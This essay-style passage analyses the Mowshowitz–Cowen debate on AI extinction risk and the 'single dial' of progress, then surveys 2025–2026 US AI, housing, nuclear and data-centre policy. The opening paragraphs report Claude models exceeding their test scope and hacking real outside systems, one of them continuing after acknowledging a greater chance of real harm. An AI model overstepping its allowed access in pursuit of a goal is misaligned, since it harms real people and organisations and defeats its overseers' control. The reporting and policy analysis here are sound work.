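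Hacking tests have produced more serious cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

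Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had a partial excuse, because their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

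None of this shows how often models break rules in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incident as severe as the four. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic stresses that in the four break-ins the models kept trying to solve the exercise, never hid evidence, and in some cases tried to stop.

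These models pursued an assigned goal too hard. So Mowshowitz was too generous about rules. The way the models broke them supports another part of his argument, that an AI working towards a goal will seek access its owner never meant it to have.

### Would a formal model help?

Cowen complains that nobody has formally modeled the danger. He wants a model with stated assumptions and a result that other researchers can check. Mowshowitz replied that each critic doubts a different step. One thinks AI will never become capable enough, another that it will have no goals, and a third that people will keep control. A model that answered one critic in detail would seem irrelevant to the others.

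That explains why no single model would settle the debate, but the critics' doubts still need answers. Suppose an argument has five steps and each of five critics rejects a different one. Four critics accept any given step, but none accepts the conclusion. Similarly, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, should give the whole chain only about 33%.

Mowshowitz would object to treating his argument as a chain of necessary steps. He believes that once AI is more capable than people, many different routes lead to the same bad outcome, so blocking one of them helps little. Cowen sees a particular, distant scenario that needs many things to happen. This difference explains much of their disagreement. By building a model, each of them could at least specify which steps are necessary and which have substitutes.

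A formal model can also hide the disputed point in an assumption. Jedlička criticises one by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, the point at which its progress escapes human control. The model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, so it excludes the laws and protests a sceptic would expect. The two-firm example has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion depends on whether removing human approval really makes a firm grow 10% faster.

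Roberts thought that both sides offered only narratives. The pessimists described a more capable species replacing a weaker one, and the optimists described technologies that had frightened people but turned out well. This was largely true in June 2023. Researchers can now test some parts of the pessimists' story by giving a model a goal and an obstacle and counting how often it goes around the obstacle. They could also test the part about competition by comparing the growth and the cost of mistakes at similar companies that do and do not require people to approve an AI's decisions.

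## Can one campaign for progress and against AGI at once?

Mowshowitz told Roberts that asking for one narrow rule on the most dangerous AI systems may lead to worse rules for useful products and leave the danger in place.

### The mutation case

Mowshowitz's essay includes a harder version of the problem. In it, you have strong evidence during the pandemic of a 50% chance that Covid will mutate into a threat to human survival unless the whole world suppresses it. Most people don't believe you. Slightly stricter precautions would hardly change the odds. Only real suppression combined with a bold research project would help, and only if it happened fast, but no mainstream politician would consider it. Mowshowitz thinks that simply joining the side that wanted more precautions would probably have made matters worse. He calls what you should have done instead a "good question" and doesn't answer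 it.

If mild measures lowered the risk of human extinction from 50% to 49%, they would on average save nearly 80 million of the world's almost eight billion people, which would justify a lot of inconvenience. So the case against mild measures holds only if they make strong measures less likely, perhaps by using up the public's patience or by persuading politicians that they have dealt with the problem. Mild measures could just as well make strong ones more likely, since they can give a government staff, data and legal powers that it can use later.

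### Why turn up a dial that includes AI?

Mowshowitz wants technological progress with a narrow exception for dangerous AI. But if a single dial controlled all progress, including dangerous AI, he would turn it up. He accepts that this might get everyone killed, possibly sooner than otherwise, and says he would take the risk without hesitation.

The two positions are consistent because the second is his answer to a forced choice. He is comparing today's world with a somewhat freer one, since he does not expect anyone to offer him a setting that is too high. His reasons are mostly about how people make decisions. People who are not struggling have time to think and are secure enough to speak up when something seems wrong. People also need a future worth protecting before they will make sacrifices for it. He thinks Cowen and Andreessen, for example, might accept more caution about AI if everything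 else were going well.

That last argument works only if AI and other kinds of progress can be sped up or slowed down separately. It supports building more homes and power plants while restraining AI, which Mowshowitz already favors, but it does little to justify speeding everything up together.

The other reasons fit some of his fears better than others. If the main danger is that frightened or desperate people will gamble on AI, prosperity should help. On the episode, though, he was most worried that competition would push companies to hand over one decision after another to AI. Firms in a rich and cheerful country would still compete, so prosperity would help only by making voters and governments more willing to impose a common rule and accept the lost growth.

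Timing is also a problem, because new housing and cheaper energy take years to change how a society feels, and AI may develop faster than that. One reader of the essay thought AGI was likely within a decade or so whatever anyone said, and that even a believer in the dial should not cheer for AGI, because a small delay would improve the odds of a good outcome. Another replied that not everyone expects AGI that soon or thinks delay is as valuable. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has much more reason to turn up the whole dial than someone who expects it in 2028.

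### Hanson's descendants

Robin Hanson, whose Covid proposal Cowen had criticised, also supports technological progress, but he makes no exception for AI. He expects machines to replace biological humans eventually, regards them as our descendants, and considers the alternative worse. Mowshowitz originally wrote that Hanson expected human extinction.

Hanson objected in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, asking whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" because we are now so different from them. Mowshowitz answered that Hanson expected computer programs to replace people much faster than that, and that most of the programs would not share human values. He nevertheless apologised for not checking first and rewrote the passage to give Hanson's view and add that Mowshowitz himself would call the outcome extinction. Hanson still disputed the word "mostly", since he expected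 the machines' values to differ from ours in some respects.

The disagreement is about substance as well as wording. For a million years, each human generation has raised the next in an unbroken line. Whether machines that learned from human writing continue that line depends partly on how many of our values they keep, which is the point on which Hanson corrected Mowshowitz. The disagreement also complicates any alliance for progress, because two people can both want more technological progress and still disagree about whether the result would be a triumph or the end of humanity.

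### What the essay offers

Mowshowitz proposes several bargains to people who believe the one-dial theory. He wants both sides to discuss frankly how far it is true, which policies would work and what evidence would change their minds. He says that if the theory is right, this conversation is safe because most of the public will ignore it.

He also suggests that people worried about extinction could concentrate on private, targeted work with AI companies and key officials. In exchange, believers in the dial would support that work privately. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risk, and Mowshowitz advises him to politely decline to discuss it in public instead of making poor arguments.

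Another bargain would replace calls to slow down with calls for developers to spend about a dollar on keeping AI from killing people for every dollar they spend on making it more capable. Mowshowitz takes this idea partly from Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress, and partly from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Mowshowitz admits that this is far more than even Anthropic was spending, but he points out that people also devote enormous effort to civilising one another.

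Finally, both camps could campaign together for housing, transport, energy, immigration and science. People worried about AGI would show that they do not oppose progress, and the optimists would have causes besides AI.

These offers are sensible, but Cowen cannot promise that investors will stop lobbying, and Mowshowitz cannot keep other people who fear AI from organising protests. A reader of the essay also doubted that quiet work would remain an option. The reader argued that a mass movement against AI might arise whether or not the experts wanted one, and that it would probably be stupider if they stayed out of it.

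Mowshowitz has worked most on the last bargain. In 2022, before writing the essay, he founded Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that looks for neglected policy reforms. Its main target has been the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. It has also taken an interest in housing and environmental review.

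Mowshowitz has publicly campaigned both for progress and against AGI. On AI, he analyzed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models, in detail and supported it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025 he backed narrower state safety laws and opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He has also argued against selling China advanced AI chips.

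### Progress advocates who reject the single dial

A year after the essay, Crawford debated these questions with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*. Collier spoke as an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, she suggested that progress advocates may be assuming society has only one control over progress, and can only turn it up and hope for the best. Crawford denied this outright, saying "there is not a single dial of progress."

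Crawford agreed that society can and should steer which technologies people create, but he doubted its ability to steer well. Collier mentioned that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, had once thought people might need to build AGI sooner to protect themselves from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford thought this showed how hard it is to know in advance which technology deserves the exception. He also thought that people who praise steering in the abstract soon move to general calls to slow or stop a field, and that this was happening with AI.

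Crawford supported thorough testing before release, monitoring afterwards, company plans for handling more dangerous models, and stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency that had to approve AI systems before release. Mowshowitz could accept the measures Crawford supported and still find them inadequate, but the two would then be arguing about particular policies, which is what the essay called for.

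Collier conceded the main worry behind the one-dial theory. She said that overregulating nuclear power was a terrible mistake, and that it grew out of quite reasonable fears of nuclear weapons and fallout. When people try to draw attention to a real risk, she said, "it's hard to control the magnitude of the response." Her example suits Mowshowitz's purposes better than Covid does, because fear of one use of a technology did lasting damage to another, though the damage stayed within one field.

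### Which AI rules did the United States write?

If the one-dial theory is right, warnings about extinction should have led to rules about everyday AI but few about catastrophe. The federal government has done little about either, far less than the states. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

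California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation*. The law is narrow in the way Mowshowitz wanted. It applies to developers of the most capable AI models (frontier models) and addresses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The dangers it lists include a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

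Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds compulsory audits by outside firms from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Neither OpenAI nor AEI treated a rule about frontier models as an attack on technology in general.

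These laws are a small part of state AI legislation. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws passed by the states in 2025, 28 of which placed specific requirements on private developers or users of AI. Only the California and New York laws dealt with frontier safety. In 2026 legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills about chatbots, and at least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category Engine tracked. California added another set in September, including limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

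Most of the rules therefore concern everyday uses, as a believer in the dial would expect. But nearly every leading American developer operates or sells in California, so that state's rules have more reach than their number suggests. OpenAI described the result as a few large states setting the standard for the whole country.

The frontier laws remain mild. They require companies to publish plans and report accidents, but none would stop a company from building AGI. That is uncomfortably close to the mutation case. But Illinois started from the California and New York requirements and added audits, so at least in this instance a mild measure led to a stronger one.

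### Did restriction spread to housing and nuclear power?

Over the same period, governments loosened some of the controls that progress advocates most dislike:

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Federal ADVANCE Act | Faster and cheaper licensing of new nuclear reactors |
| May 2025 | Executive order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors |
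| June 2025 | California's AB 130 | Most new housing within cities exempt from the state's environmental review |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | New safety duties for frontier AI developers |
| October 2025 | California's SB 79 | Taller apartment buildings allowed near major transit stops |
| October 2025 | California's SB 243 | New duties for companies that offer companion chatbots |

California is the clearest example of a government regulating some areas more and others less at the same time. Within about two weeks, its governor signed one law that tightened control of frontier AI, another that made it easier to build homes, and a third that restricted chatbots.

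These reforms did not remove every obstacle. In October 2026, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* still described a bipartisan federal deal on permits as only possible. New reactors also take many years to build, so faster licensing has not yet produced much electricity. But the trend is clearly toward fewer obstacles, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a period when Americans became more worried about AI.

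Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, come closer to supporting the theory. Opponents of AI and opponents of local construction can both vote against them. On 3 November 2026, all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against them (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and others banned them altogether.

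The voters' stated reasons were mostly about water, electricity, noise and land, not extinction. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that an organiser in El Paso, Texas, said rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. A ban in an Ohio town won't prevent AGI, since the developer can build elsewhere, but enough bans could slow the whole industry. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

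### Did AI become a partisan issue?

Mowshowitz told Roberts in 2023 that there was almost no partisan split over AI. This has held up well among voters. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Trapnell cites an October 2026 poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so that majority must include many of his voters.

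State legislators show a similar pattern. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found more bipartisan agreement on AI laws than in the year before. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties raised lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots in the midterm campaign.

National politicians are more divided. The Trump administration tried to override state AI laws, while Democrats used data centres against their opponents in several important races. Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats won large majorities in both houses, so a cause that voters of both parties share may become associated with one party.

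Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to that victory. Hashim thinks it did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford take a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), arguing that few people voted on AI alone but that it touched on the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the rich. Someone who votes on those grounds may have no opinion about progress.

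The results also make some of Cowen's advice look better. He had suggested that people worried about extinction recruit car dealers in Republican states, because they have political influence. Mowshowitz dismissed this in the comments on his essay as no way to get anyone to try it. Three years later, opposition to the AI industry was strong in small Ohio towns and rural Texas counties, though it was about electricity and taxes.

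Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong law early in 2027 that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. If it does, public anger about mundane risks will have helped produce a law against catastrophic ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Mowshowitz feared. Hashim also notes that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well, while Leading the Future, an industry group that Andreessen's firm helped fund, lost the only competitive race it entered. But Trump would have to sign the law, and Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over AI. They also think voters will judge the party by whether its policies affect their daily lives, which gives Democrats a reason to put chatbots and electricity bills first.

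### Would these rules have come anyway?

It is clear which laws passed, but much less clear why. Chatbot laws followed lawsuits by parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Data centre bans followed construction near people's homes. Both might have passed even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. If so, they are not evidence that a narrow warning leads to broad restrictions.

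Federal policy may also have influenced what the states chose to regulate. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a national law to override them, though the proposed law would leave child safety and data centre infrastructure to the states. Tech Policy Press found that state laws then shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and suggests that federal pressure helped cause the change. The shift could therefore mean that legislators avoided frontier AI for fear of a lawsuit, or that they failed to distinguish the risk of extinction from local problems such as data centre noise.

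The housing and nuclear reforms have their own causes too. High rents made it easier to change planning rules, and AI's need for electricity gave politicians a new reason to want reactors. If demand from AI did speed up nuclear licensing, progress in one field helped another, and the dial metaphor is right on that point. The reforms still count against a strict version of the theory, because they happened while AI rules were tightening. They cannot rule out a weaker version, in which the reforms would have gone further without the fear of AI.
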